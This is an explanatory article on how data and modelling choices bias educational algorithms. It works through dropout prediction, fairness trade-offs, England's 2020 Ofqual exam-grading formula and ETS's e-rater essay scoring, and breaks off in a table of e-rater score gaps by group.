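# Bias in educational AI: how data collection and modelling assumptions lead to wrong grades and predictions

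## How student models are built and where bias enters

Algorithmic bias in education occurs when the software that schools, examination bodies and colleges use to judge students is systematically less accurate, or less favourable, for one group of students than for another, without good reason. Such software may mark essays or spoken English, estimate which skills a student has mastered, or predict who will fail a course or drop out. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a 2022 review by Baker and Hawn, gathered studies, most of them from the United States, that found such gaps by race, nationality, gender, native language, parents' education and social class, among others. The problem became widely known in 2020, when England's exam regulator used a formula to grade school-leavers.

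At the centre of most of this software stands a predictive model, a formula that turns facts about a student into a score. Developers feed a computer the records of past students whose outcomes they know, and the computer adjusts the formula until its scores reproduce those outcomes as closely as possible. The recorded outcome, such as a human mark or the entry "graduated on time", is the label. (England's formula was an exception, since officials wrote it by hand.)

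People make choices at every step of this work. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), MIT computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag sorted the harms that models cause by the step at which each begins. They distinguished historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. A 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, adds a seventh type, learning bias. Baker and Hawn applied the original six types to schools.

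### A dropout model from start to finish

Suppose a school district wants an early warning system, a model that scores every fourteen-year-old's risk of leaving school without a diploma, so that counsellors can help those at highest risk.

The district first has to choose a target, the quantity that the model will predict. Its staff want to know which students need help, but their files record something narrower, such as whether each past student graduated within four years. A student who took five years or finished elsewhere is counted as a failure. Suresh and Guttag treat such a stand-in as a source of measurement bias when it oversimplifies what matters or works differently across groups. They give the example of a college that measures student success by grade average and so ignores other signs of success, which differ across the population. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness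 in Education*, add that grade averages also reflect graders' prejudice and unequal access to learning resources.

An accurate target can still do harm. Suppose students from poor families in the district really have left school more often because they lacked money and support. A model that reproduces this pattern will rate poor students as likely to leave, year after year. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. It arises even from flawless data, because the world the data describe falls short of what people want the model to promote. Eynon's *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* gives the example of a careers guidance system that might never suggest science or technology to girls because few women work in those fields now.

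Next the district collects its records. Representation bias enters when the training data include too few people from some groups for the model to work well on them. This can happen even when the data are complete. Baker and Hawn cite a study that covered all the undergraduates at one university, more than 14,000 people, of whom 44 were Indigenous, and its models gave unstable results for those 44. They suggest pooling data from several universities in such cases. They also explain that such gaps persist because some city districts heavily restrict research, remote rural schools are expensive to visit, and some poor schools lack good data systems. Data can also become less representative with age, since ten-year-old files describe the students of ten years ago.

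Someone then has to label each past student as a graduate or a dropout. Suppose one school writes "transferred" beside a student who stops coming, and another writes "dropped out". If the two schools serve different neighbourhoods, the label records the same event differently for different groups, which is a simple form of measurement bias. Marks, conduct reports and admissions decisions are more open to this bias because each involves a person's judgement. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, warn that if past evaluators unjustly favoured some applicants, a model that learns from their decisions may inherit the favouritism.

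The model predicts from inputs such as attendance, marks, suspensions and test scores, which can also mismeasure students. Eynon notes that students from different social backgrounds are diagnosed with dyslexia at different rates, so a "dyslexia" column partly records social class. Kizilcec and Lee point to grades in Advanced Placement courses, the college-level courses that some American high schools offer. An admissions model that rewards these grades disadvantages applicants whose schools didn't offer the courses, and those schools are disproportionately in low-income districts.

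The district may decide to leave out race and sex, which are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. The remaining inputs usually still include proxies, which are stand-ins for the missing attributes. A postcode can indicate race, and several inputs that each correlate weakly with sex can together reveal it. Leaving protected attributes out can even be counterproductive. Kizilcec and Lee describe a study of college admissions in which adding race made the predictions more accurate and raised the share of Black applicants predicted to succeed. Another study, of college dropout, found that demographic inputs made no difference to accuracy or fairness, and Kizilcec and Lee conclude that the merits of leaving them out may be mostly symbolic. Including them is also risky, because the formula may, for example, deduct five points from every member of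 a group. According to Baker and Hawn, a survey of educational data mining found that roughly half of the papers with demographic data used at least one such attribute as an input without checking the model's results by group.

The computer fits the formula by adjusting it to make the error over all past students as small as possible, but one formula may have to serve students who differ. In most of the district, twenty missed days may be a strong sign that a student is disengaging, but for students with a chronic illness they may mean only hospital visits. A single formula gives absences a single weight, which will be wrong for the ill students and perhaps slightly wrong for everyone else, a problem called aggregation bias. Baker and Hawn give the example of software that infers students' emotions. Detectors trained on urban, suburban and rural students together did worse for all three groups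 than detectors trained on each group alone. However, separate models each have fewer students to learn from, which brings back the scarcity of data that causes representation bias.

The objective used to fit a model can also widen a gap between groups, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. If a small group contributes little to the total error, predicting that group accurately does little to reduce it. Developers sometimes respond by repeating the small group's records in the training data. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, reports that this can make the problem worse, because the model then relies too heavily on a few repeated examples and exaggerates their patterns. Eynon adds that the people who make these choices hold assumptions about learning that they rarely report and that outsiders rarely get to question.

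Before anyone uses the model, its developers test it on past students whose records they did not use to build it. Evaluation bias arises when those students differ from the ones it will later score, or when the developers rely on a measure that hides important failures. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen dropout above a randomly chosen graduate (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A model can perform well overall but very poorly for a small group. At the university with 44 Indigenous students, a model could misjudge every one of them and lose only about 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. Auditors therefore compare groups directly, with measures such as ABROCA.

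The model outputs a probability, but counsellors need a list, so the district sets a threshold, the score at which it flags a student. Unless the model predicts perfectly, any threshold produces both false alarms, where a flagged student would have graduated, and misses, where a student who gets no flag drops out. Lowering the threshold finds more of the students at risk but adds false alarms. Baker, Hawn and Lee explain in a 2023 chapter for the OECD that if the model finds a smaller share of the at-risk students in a disadvantaged group, many of them will go without help they need. They add that if more of that group's flags are wrong, many will sit through help they do not need, which at best wastes their time.

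Flagging a student can do harm as well as waste time. Teachers may expect less of a flagged student and act accordingly, and the student's work may then decline, a pattern psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) raises the same danger and advises colleges to measure whether a flag helps or harms the student. Deployment bias is the broader problem of people using a model for something other than its intended purpose. Baker and Hawn give the hypothetical example of a school that assigns participation grades using a disengagement detector built to help teachers adjust their lessons. Schools could likewise use the district's dropout scores to decide who gets into advanced courses.

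Even when counsellors use a dropout score as intended, they rely on it for something its developers didn't test. The score estimates who will leave, not who would stay if given a tutor. Kizilcec and Lee describe a very large field experiment in online higher education in which researchers used machine learning to match students with interventions. Even with the best models, students did no better than when everyone was assigned the same intervention or a random one. The counsellors' response to this year's flags also changes who graduates, and those outcomes become part of the data for the next model.

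### Why a biased label is the hardest fault to find

Most research on algorithmic bias is about measuring fairness, adjusting how models are fitted, or correcting their finished scores. Baker and Hawn argue that the most serious obstacles arise earlier, in the data, because faults there can keep these methods from removing a bias or even detecting it. If a company collects data only from well-off suburban children, it has no reason to expect its model to work for poor children in cities. Developers can find that fault by counting the records, but a biased label is harder to detect because they use the same label to train the model and to test it. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts violence at school. If staff write up Black students more often than White students for the same behaviour, developers cannot use those records to establish whether the model works equally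 well for both groups.

Suppose Group A and Group B have 1,000 students each, and 100 students (10%) in each group seriously misbehave during a year. Staff record 40% of the cases in Group A and 80% in Group B, so the files show 40 offenders in Group A and 80 in Group B. A model that perfectly reproduces the files flags exactly those 120 students. It rates Group B as twice as risky as Group A, 8% against 4%, although the two groups behave alike. When the developers test the model against the files, they find no errors in either group, but it misses 60 of the 100 students who misbehaved in Group A and 20 of the 100 in Group B.

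A better model would fail the same test. Suppose another model flagged all 200 students who misbehaved and nobody else. When checked against the files, 60 of its 100 flags in Group A and 20 of its 100 flags in Group B would count as false alarms. The model would look inaccurate and biased against Group A, even though it was right about every student.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not remove the bias. With 10,000 students in each group, the records would still show 400 offenders in one group and 800 in the other. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One finds that a model misses heart attacks in women, adds more women's records, and sees it improve. The other finds that a hiring model underrates women and adds more women's applications, but sees no improvement, because the model is trained to predict human ratings and the new ratings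 reflect the same prejudice.

Direct evidence is scarce because it requires a data set with both the biased label and the true one. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used such a set, which combines the records and real exam results of 856 students with labels from human annotators whom researchers had primed to judge male students unfavourably. When the researchers scored several correction methods against the annotators' labels, the methods that had removed less of the bias wrongly appeared to perform better. Biased labels can also hide a widening gap between groups. In an experiment on photographs of faces in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers raised the level of label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap measured with the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

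Mislabelling part of a group's training data can bias a model at least as much as leaving the group out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by altering training data while leaving test data intact. It measures the gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases that a model finds. On US census data about income, deleting every woman from the training set raised the gap from 8 to 21 percentage points. Keeping all the women but relabelling one in five of the high earners among them as low earners also raised it to 21, and relabelling all of those high earners raised it to 55. On chest X-rays, deleting the women raised the gap from 1 to 6 points, while relabelling a fifth of their positive scans raised it to 9. The effect was greatest where other inputs were strong proxies for a person's group. Where proxies were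 weak, as in the data on reoffending and on employment, even complete relabelling made no statistically significant difference.

None of these data sets came from schools, and real prejudice is more complicated than randomly flipped labels, so the effects may differ in size in schools. The ranking still supports Baker and Hawn's concern about labels, but it fits less well with their equal concern about missing groups. However, a study of dropout prediction that Kizilcec and Lee cite found that training data with too many men made predictions less accurate for women.

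Another objection is that blaming the data excuses the developers. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the idea that data is the only cause of bias as one of the field's persistent myths. She lists modelling choices that can do harm by themselves, including the measure of error and the way developers tune and validate a model. The list is right, and Baker and Hawn do not deny it. But if the label is sound, a careful developer can find most of those faults by testing the model group by group. Discovering that the label is unsound requires evidence from outside the records, such as an anonymous survey of behaviour. Where the label cannot be trusted, Baker and Hawn advise predicting something else.

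### Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Even if the district's label is sound, the district still has to decide what would make its model fair, and the main definitions of fairness conflict. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than White ones to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the competing definitions, which are easy to apply to schools.

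Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes in every group. For example, 80% of the students given an 80% chance of graduating should graduate, whichever group they belong to. If the model only flags likely dropouts, the corresponding requirement is that the same share of flags be correct in each group, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Equal error rates require the model to wrongly flag the same share of eventual graduates in each group, and to miss the same share of eventual dropouts. Statistical parity requires only that the model flag the same share of each group.

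Kizilcec and Lee show that a model can be plainly unfair even if its flags are equally reliable for men and women. Suppose 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. If the model flags every man, a quarter of those flags are correct. If it also flags only a handful of women, a quarter of whom drop out, its flags are equally reliable for both groups, but most of the women at risk get no help.

The definitions also conflict whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Suppose again that Group A and Group B have 1,000 students each, and that 100 students in Group A and 300 in Group B will drop out. In each group, the model flags 70% of the students who will drop out, and half of all the students it flags will drop out.

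| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will drop out | 100 | 300 |
| Will graduate | 900 | 700 |
| Students flagged | 140 | 420 |
| Dropouts caught | 70 | 210 |
| Dropouts missed | 30 | 90 |
| False alarms | 70 | 210 |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 7.8% | 30% |

A student in Group B who is going to graduate is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in Group A, although the model is equally thorough and its flags are equally reliable. No carelessness produced this. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of dropouts caught and *v* the share of flags that are right, then the model catches *pc* of all students, and it must raise *pc*(1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms along the way. Dividing by the share who graduate gives Chouldechova's equation:

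false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

With *v* and *c* the same in both groups, only *p* is left to vary, and the false-alarm rate has to vary with it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. They asked for calibration in each group, and also that dropouts receive the same average score in both groups, and graduates likewise. The proof needs only a little algebra. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of students in it who drop out, 100 in Group A and 300 in Group B. Call the graduates' average score *x* and the dropouts' average score *y*. Then

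900*x* + 100*y* = 100 for Group A, and 700*x* + 300*y* = 300 for Group B.

The first equation gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/9 and the second gives *x* = 3(1 − *y*)/7. Both can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the model must give every dropout a risk of 100% and every graduate a risk of zero. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly satisfy all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

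Predictions in education are far from perfect. Kizilcec and Lee report a competition in which hundreds of researchers used years of detailed survey data to predict life outcomes. The best model explained only 20% of the variation in high-school grades.

So the district has to accept a trade-off, and the example shows how large each one would be. If it kept its flags equally reliable in both groups and brought Group B's false alarm rate down to Group A's, the model would catch only about 54 of Group B's 300 dropouts, down from 210. It could instead choose equal error rates, say 70% of dropouts caught and 30% of graduates falsely flagged in both groups. Then 50% of Group B's flags would be right but only 21% of Group A's, and a counsellor would have good reason to treat the two groups' flags differently. Statistical parity would produce errors even if the district could predict every dropout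 perfectly. If it flagged 280 students in each group, at least 180 of Group A's flags would be false alarms, and at least 20 of Group B's dropouts would be missed.

Chouldechova tends to favour equal error rates, at least in some cases, and a developer can approach them by setting a different threshold for each group. Different thresholds treat two students with the same score differently because of their race or sex, which other accounts of fairness rule out. Chouldechova was also writing about penalties, where a false alarm can lead to somebody losing their freedom. In the district, a high false-alarm rate may be tolerable if a flag reliably brings good tutoring and nothing else, because missing a student who needs help is then the worse error. But if a flag brings lower expectations, Group B's 30% false-alarm rate does serious harm.

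These calculations all assume that the recorded outcomes are true. Chouldechova warns that this assumption may fail for crime, because the police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, and may catch offenders from some groups more often than others. Statistical parity is the only one of these criteria that doesn't use the label. In the misbehaviour example, the model that predicted the files perfectly passed every other test, and only its flagging rates, 4% and 8%, would have raised a doubt. But the rates would differ in the same way if Group B really did misbehave twice as often, so someone would have to find out how staff kept the records to tell whether they were biased.

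## England's 2020 exam grades

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams in England to slow the spread of coronavirus, including GCSEs, which students take at sixteen, and A levels, which they take at eighteen and which universities use to choose between applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to produce about 718,000 A-level grades and 4.8 million GCSE grades by August. It would have no exam results to check those grades against, whereas a school district can check a dropout model's predictions after a few years by seeing who graduated.

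Ofqual settled on a formula that used no machine learning. Its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), sets out the calculation. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, said in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that the lessons still apply to AI. It observed that people use terms such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "AI" interchangeably, and addressed its findings to all of them.

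For every student in every subject, schools sent the exam boards a centre assessment grade, which was Ofqual's term for the grade the school judged the student would most likely have earned. They also sent the student's rank among everyone the school had entered for the subject.

Awarding the teachers' grades would have been simplest, but they were much higher than normal results. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were an A or better, compared with 37.7% of the teachers' grades for 2020. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Suppose ten students each had a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. Giving all ten a B would be the best guess for each student, but the exams would have produced only about six Bs.

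Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings more than their grades, because research shows that people are better at comparing students with one another than at judging them against an abstract standard. The education secretary had also directed it to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. So for most classes, Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings, set aside their grades, and used the formula to determine how many of each grade a school would receive.

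### The calculation

For an A level, the exam boards first calculated the share, *c*, of the school's students who had earned each grade or better in the subject over the previous three years.

They then adjusted it for the ability of the new students, which they estimated from average GCSE scores. They sorted students nationally into ten bands by GCSE score and recorded how each band had done in the subject. In Ofqual's worked example, 36.1% of the top band had earned an A*, the highest grade, against 0.2% of the sixth band. Applying these national rates to the school's past students gives *p*, the share who would have reached the grade if they had done as well as similar students elsewhere. Applying them to this year's students gives *q*. Some students have no GCSE record on file, so the boards scaled the adjustment by *r*, the share of students with a record, taken from the past or the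 present group, whichever was lower. The predicted share for this year was

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

A hypothetical school has entered 60 students for a subject over three years, and none earned an A*. If this year's students have the same GCSE scores as their predecessors, *q* equals *p* and the predicted share of A*s is zero, whatever grades the teachers submitted.

Now suppose the school enters 20 students who match their predecessors, except that Maya, who is in the top band, replaces a student from the sixth. Her teachers have ranked her first and given her an A*. All the students have GCSE records, so *r* is 1. Maya raises the expected share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.2)/20, or about 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation for the other grades, using the rates in Ofqual's example, gives the following.

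| Grade or better | Past share (*c*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | Predicted share (*P*) | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 10% | +3.7 | 13.7% | 3 |
| B | 30% | +3.9 | 33.9% | 7 |
| C | 60% | +2.7 | 62.7% | 13 |
| D | 85% | +1.1 | 86.1% | 17 |
| E | 95% | +0.2 | 95.2% | 19 |

The boards fitted the ranked students into this distribution from the top down. Since 1.8% of 20 students is about a third of a student, nobody gets an A*, and Maya gets an A along with the two students ranked below her. Even if the teachers had expected a D for the student in last place, that student gets a U, which is a fail, because 5% of past students failed.

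Finally, the boards gave each student an artificial mark, spaced by rank within each grade, and moved the national grade boundaries until the totals came close to the national prediction. On this scale an A starts at 500 and an A* at 600. Maya's mark is 594, so she would get an A* only if the national boundary fell by about six marks.

An A was a reasonable guess from the data the formula used, because it is the most common grade for students in the top band in Ofqual's example. But Maya's teachers knew her work, and the formula used their knowledge only to rank her first. Even her GCSE results counted only through their effect on the class average. If the school had had a second student of the same standard, it would have received one A*, which would have gone to whichever of the two the teachers ranked higher.

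Very small classes were an exception, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. Ofqual measured class size by *n*, the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Students received their teachers' grades if *n* was below 5, and the formula alone decided if it was above 15. In between, the boards blended the distribution of teachers' grades with the formula's, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − *n*)/10. A school that entered six students this year and in each of the three previous years would have an *n* of 9, so its teachers' grades would get 60% of the weight. At schools with steady numbers, classes of three or fewer received their teachers' grades, while the formula alone decided grades in classes of ten or more.

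### Three assumptions and the errors they caused

The formula assumed that a school's results would resemble its past results. This penalised exceptional students, like Maya, in schools with modest records, and all the students in schools that were improving. Ofqual considered projecting each school's trend forward but decided against it, because an earlier analysis of GCSE results had found very few lasting trends. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the average national change two years running. That is a good reason not to extrapolate, but it does not mean that schools' results are predictable. In Ofqual's tests on GCSE English, real results changed more from year to year than the formula's predictions did. Relying on past results also carried forward any disadvantages that had produced them, a problem known as historical bias.

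The formula also assumed that the teachers' rankings were exact. At the invented school, the student in third place gets an A and the student in fourth gets a B, even if their teachers could hardly tell them apart. In a large school, the two might never have shared a teacher. Ofqual accepted this difficulty for GCSE English language and maths in schools with more than 500 entries. It let those schools rank many of their students in groups of ten, and gave everyone in a group the highest grade any member received. Other schools had to put every student in order. If prejudice had pushed some students down the ranking, the formula carried that bias into their grades. Ofqual considered a statistical correction but rejected the idea because it could not tell which schools' rankings were biased or by how much.

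The remaining assumption was that national results should not rise. Ofqual had serious reasons for this, since inflated grades would have been unfair to students from 2019 and 2021 competing for the same university places and jobs. But because overall results were nearly fixed, each grade that was too high had to be offset by one that was too low. Ofqual wrote that giving many students too low a grade would have "far more significant consequences" than the opposite error. It still decided to hold results broadly steady and be lenient only at particular points in the process.

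### The test on 2019 results

Ofqual compared eleven versions of three basic methods by using them to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data. It chose one that was among the most accurate and was also easier to run across as many as 157 qualifications and to explain to schools. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of this method's predictions were within one grade of the student's real result. The same was true in 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, and the figure reached 99% in English language, English literature and maths.

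Accuracy to within one grade is a weak test for A levels, which have only seven possible results. Based on the national figures for 2019, giving every student a B would have been accurate to within one grade for 68% of them. An applicant can also lose a university place over a single grade.

The test also favoured the formula because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by the marks they had earned in the exams. The accuracy figures therefore show how well the formula would work if every teacher ranked students perfectly. In past research, the correlation between teachers' estimates and real grades was between 0.76 and 0.85, which is strong but well short of perfect.

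Ofqual defended the formula's accuracy by comparing it with ordinary marking, in which two examiners often disagree about a script. It found that the formula predicted a student's exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner and a senior examiner arrive at the same grade. The comparison again relies on perfect rankings. It also treats the two kinds of error as equivalent, but a harsh examiner can affect a student from any school, while the formula's errors were concentrated among students who differed from their school's previous students.

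### Results day and withdrawal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. National results still rose slightly, with 27.6% of grades at A or above.

The rise was uneven. Ofqual published these figures for the percentage of grades at A or above.

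| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Other, including free and special schools | 24.4 | 28.0 | +3.6 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local council control) | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

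The exception for small classes is the most likely explanation for the gain at independent schools. They tend to teach A levels in smaller groups and to enter more students for subjects that few people take, so more of their students kept their teachers' optimistic grades. Sixth-form colleges teach large groups, so the formula decided most of their results. The effect is clear in the figures by subject. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few students that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of As was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools had so few students, and the share of As was half a percentage point above the prediction.

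Ofqual said that such differences between types of school were normal, but the gap between the largest and smallest changes grew from 2.7 points in 2019 to 4.4 in 2020. Relative to their earlier results, independent schools gained 11%, comprehensives 10% and the colleges only 1.5%. At grade C and above, independent schools gained no more than comprehensives.

Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would push results up. It could have cancelled the effect by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided not to because those students would then have received lower grades than the evidence supported. They were still at a disadvantage when competing with students from small classes for university places.

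The formula's grades stood for four days, until the decision on 17 August to award the teachers' grades instead (notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Each student eventually received the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models and also reissued their grades. The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma some English schools teach in place of A levels, had its own 2020 model, which combined coursework, teachers' predictions and schools' past results. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

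### Ofqual's equality analysis and its critics

In its report on results day, Ofqual argued that the formula had not marked down poorer students, but many people still believed that it had. One analysis used the 2019 test to check whether the formula's errors depended on a school's mix of students. The effects were small and often statistically insignificant. The largest was in GCSE history, where the formula slightly overestimated the results of schools with many White students on free school meals, a common marker of poverty.

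In another analysis, Ofqual compared the 2020 grades with those of the two previous years. Among A-level students on free school meals, the share of grades at A or above fell from 18.1% in 2019 to 18.0% in 2020, while among other students it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap grew from 6.1 to 7.1 percentage points, but it had been 6.7 points in 2018, and Ofqual judged changes of this size to be ordinary. When it compared students with similar backgrounds and GCSE results, the only change it considered large enough to matter was that male students lost their 2019 lead of 0.11 of a grade over female students.

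These findings are good evidence that the formula did not greatly widen the average gap between rich and poor students, but weaker evidence that it was fair. The Office for Statistics Regulation pointed out that the analyses assumed that gaps should not widen, and a formula that reproduces an old gap passes that test. Ofqual's comparison of similar students also covered only the ten most popular A-level subjects, where small classes are relatively rare, so it could show little about the advantage that small classes gave.

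Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If one poor student loses a grade at a school with weak past results and another gains one at a school with strong past results, the average for poor students does not change. In A-level biology, Ofqual found that predictions were less accurate for schools with weaker past results. It argued that this did not disadvantage them, since the errors went in both directions. But lower accuracy for one group is itself a form of algorithmic bias, and a student whose grade is too low can wrongly lose a university place even if the errors balance out on average.

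Statisticians mainly criticised how Ofqual and the other regulators had worked. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for a formal review of the models the day after the A-level results came out. In Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* (2020), the society's vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, blamed a lack of transparency for distress to thousands of students. The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed with much of this when it reported the following March. It praised the regulators' integrity but found that they had placed great confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for every student while also holding national standards steady. They had shown their methods to too few outside experts and published the full details only on results day. Staff had reviewed few individual results beforehand, leaving problems to the appeals process. The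 Office called the concern over grades far below teachers' predictions "predictable" and said such cases should have been part of the checks.

### Whether the teachers' grades were fairer

The change was clearly an improvement for a student like Maya, because her grade now depended on a judgement about her own work rather than largely on other people's results. It also inflated grades, with at least 37.7% of A-level grades now at A or above. If Ofqual was right that grading a student too low does more harm than grading one too high, that inflation may have been acceptable.

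Teachers' grades were probably less consistent between schools, because teachers had no common training or standard. Some of the schools that Ofqual interviewed had given staff the school's past results as a target or adjusted grades centrally to match them, while others had done neither. Ofqual had announced in advance which years of data it would use, partly to help schools that wanted to work this way. If Maya's school had looked at its record and submitted an A, the withdrawal would not have helped her. Students at cautious schools got lower grades than similar students at generous ones, the unfairness that the formula was supposed to remove.

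Ofqual's review of earlier research found that gaps between teachers' assessments and exam results are sometimes linked to sex, ethnicity, special educational needs or having English as an additional language, but the effects tend to be small and vary by subject. When predicting A-level grades, teachers seem to be more optimistic about disadvantaged students than about others, except among high achievers, where the pattern reverses. Strong students at poor schools, for whom the formula worked worst, may therefore also have gained less than others from teachers' optimism.

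*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes the teachers' grades as schools' best judgement of what candidates would have achieved if the exams had gone ahead. Because the exams were cancelled, no one can check the teachers' grades or the formula's against actual results.

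## Essay scoring trained on human marks: e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) is an American organisation that runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. It built its essay-marking software, e-rater, to reproduce human marks as closely as possible, whereas Ofqual's formula set most teachers' grades aside. ETS began using e-rater on GRE essays in 2008. Much of what outsiders know about the software's errors comes from ETS's own researchers, and *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects many of their studies.

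### How e-rater scores an essay

Computers have marked essays in roughly this way since the 1960s. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, describe a 1968 study that used 30 measurements of each essay, such as word count, comma count and average sentence length. A weighted sum of these explained about half the variation in human marks.

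E-rater also uses a weighted sum, but its measurements, called features, are closer to what a teacher looks for. The version in ETS's GRE studies had eleven features. Four record errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style. One rewards correct prepositions and natural word combinations, and two measure word length and how sophisticated the vocabulary is. "Organisation" is the number of structural parts in the essay, and "development" is their average length. The product of these two is roughly the essay's total length, so both reward writing more. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question.

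If the features are *x*₁ to *x*₁₁, the score is

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

A computer chooses the weights, *b*, that bring the scores as close as possible to the marks human raters gave thousands of past essays. In the version of the GRE these studies examined, each person wrote an "issue" essay, which defends a view on a general topic, and an "argument" essay, which examines the flaws in somebody else's reasoning. Raters marked both from 1 to 6.

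The method assumes that the human marks are correct and picks the formula that disagrees with them least. If the raters are prejudiced, the formula learns from biased marks. The method also assumes that a feature means the same thing whoever wrote the essay, because it applies the same weights to every essay. If long essays usually contain more good ideas, the formula will reward length, even when a student reached that length with memorised paragraphs.

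ETS tested an early version by inviting 27 people, including professors and its own writing specialists, to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. The writers expected 30 of the essays to score higher than they deserved, and 26 did, six of them by only half a point. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. ETS later added filters for repetition and for essays that ignore the question.

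The two features that compare vocabulary with other answers added little. Without them, the correlation between machine and human marks fell from 0.79 to 0.76 on argument essays and from 0.80 to 0.79 on issue essays. ETS left them out of the version it adopted for the revised GRE, so it no longer had to refit the formula for every new question. That was sensible on average, but it left the filters as the only check on whether an essay was on topic.

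### Gaps between machine and human marks

To check whether e-rater favours a group, ETS calculates the standardised mean difference. This is the group's average machine score, *M*, minus its average human mark, *H*, divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

standardised mean difference = (*M* − *H*)/*s*, where *s* = √((*s*ₕ² + *s*ₘ²)/2)

Here *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ are the standard deviations of the group's human and machine marks. ETS's guidelines allow a difference of up to 0.15 for test takers as a whole and 0.10 for any one group.

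The largest gap ETS found was for mainland China. In a sample of GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010, human raters gave 4,005 issue essays from China an average of 2.96 (standard deviation 0.58), while e-rater gave them an average of 3.41 (standard deviation 0.76). The gap is 0.45 points and *s* is 0.676, so the standardised mean difference is 0.67, more than six times the limit. (ETS printed 0.68, probably because it worked from unrounded averages.) Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that where machine scores replace human ones, it may be better to divide by the human standard deviation alone, which would give 0.78. These are ETS's figures for some of the groups.

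| Group (issue essays) | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
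| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

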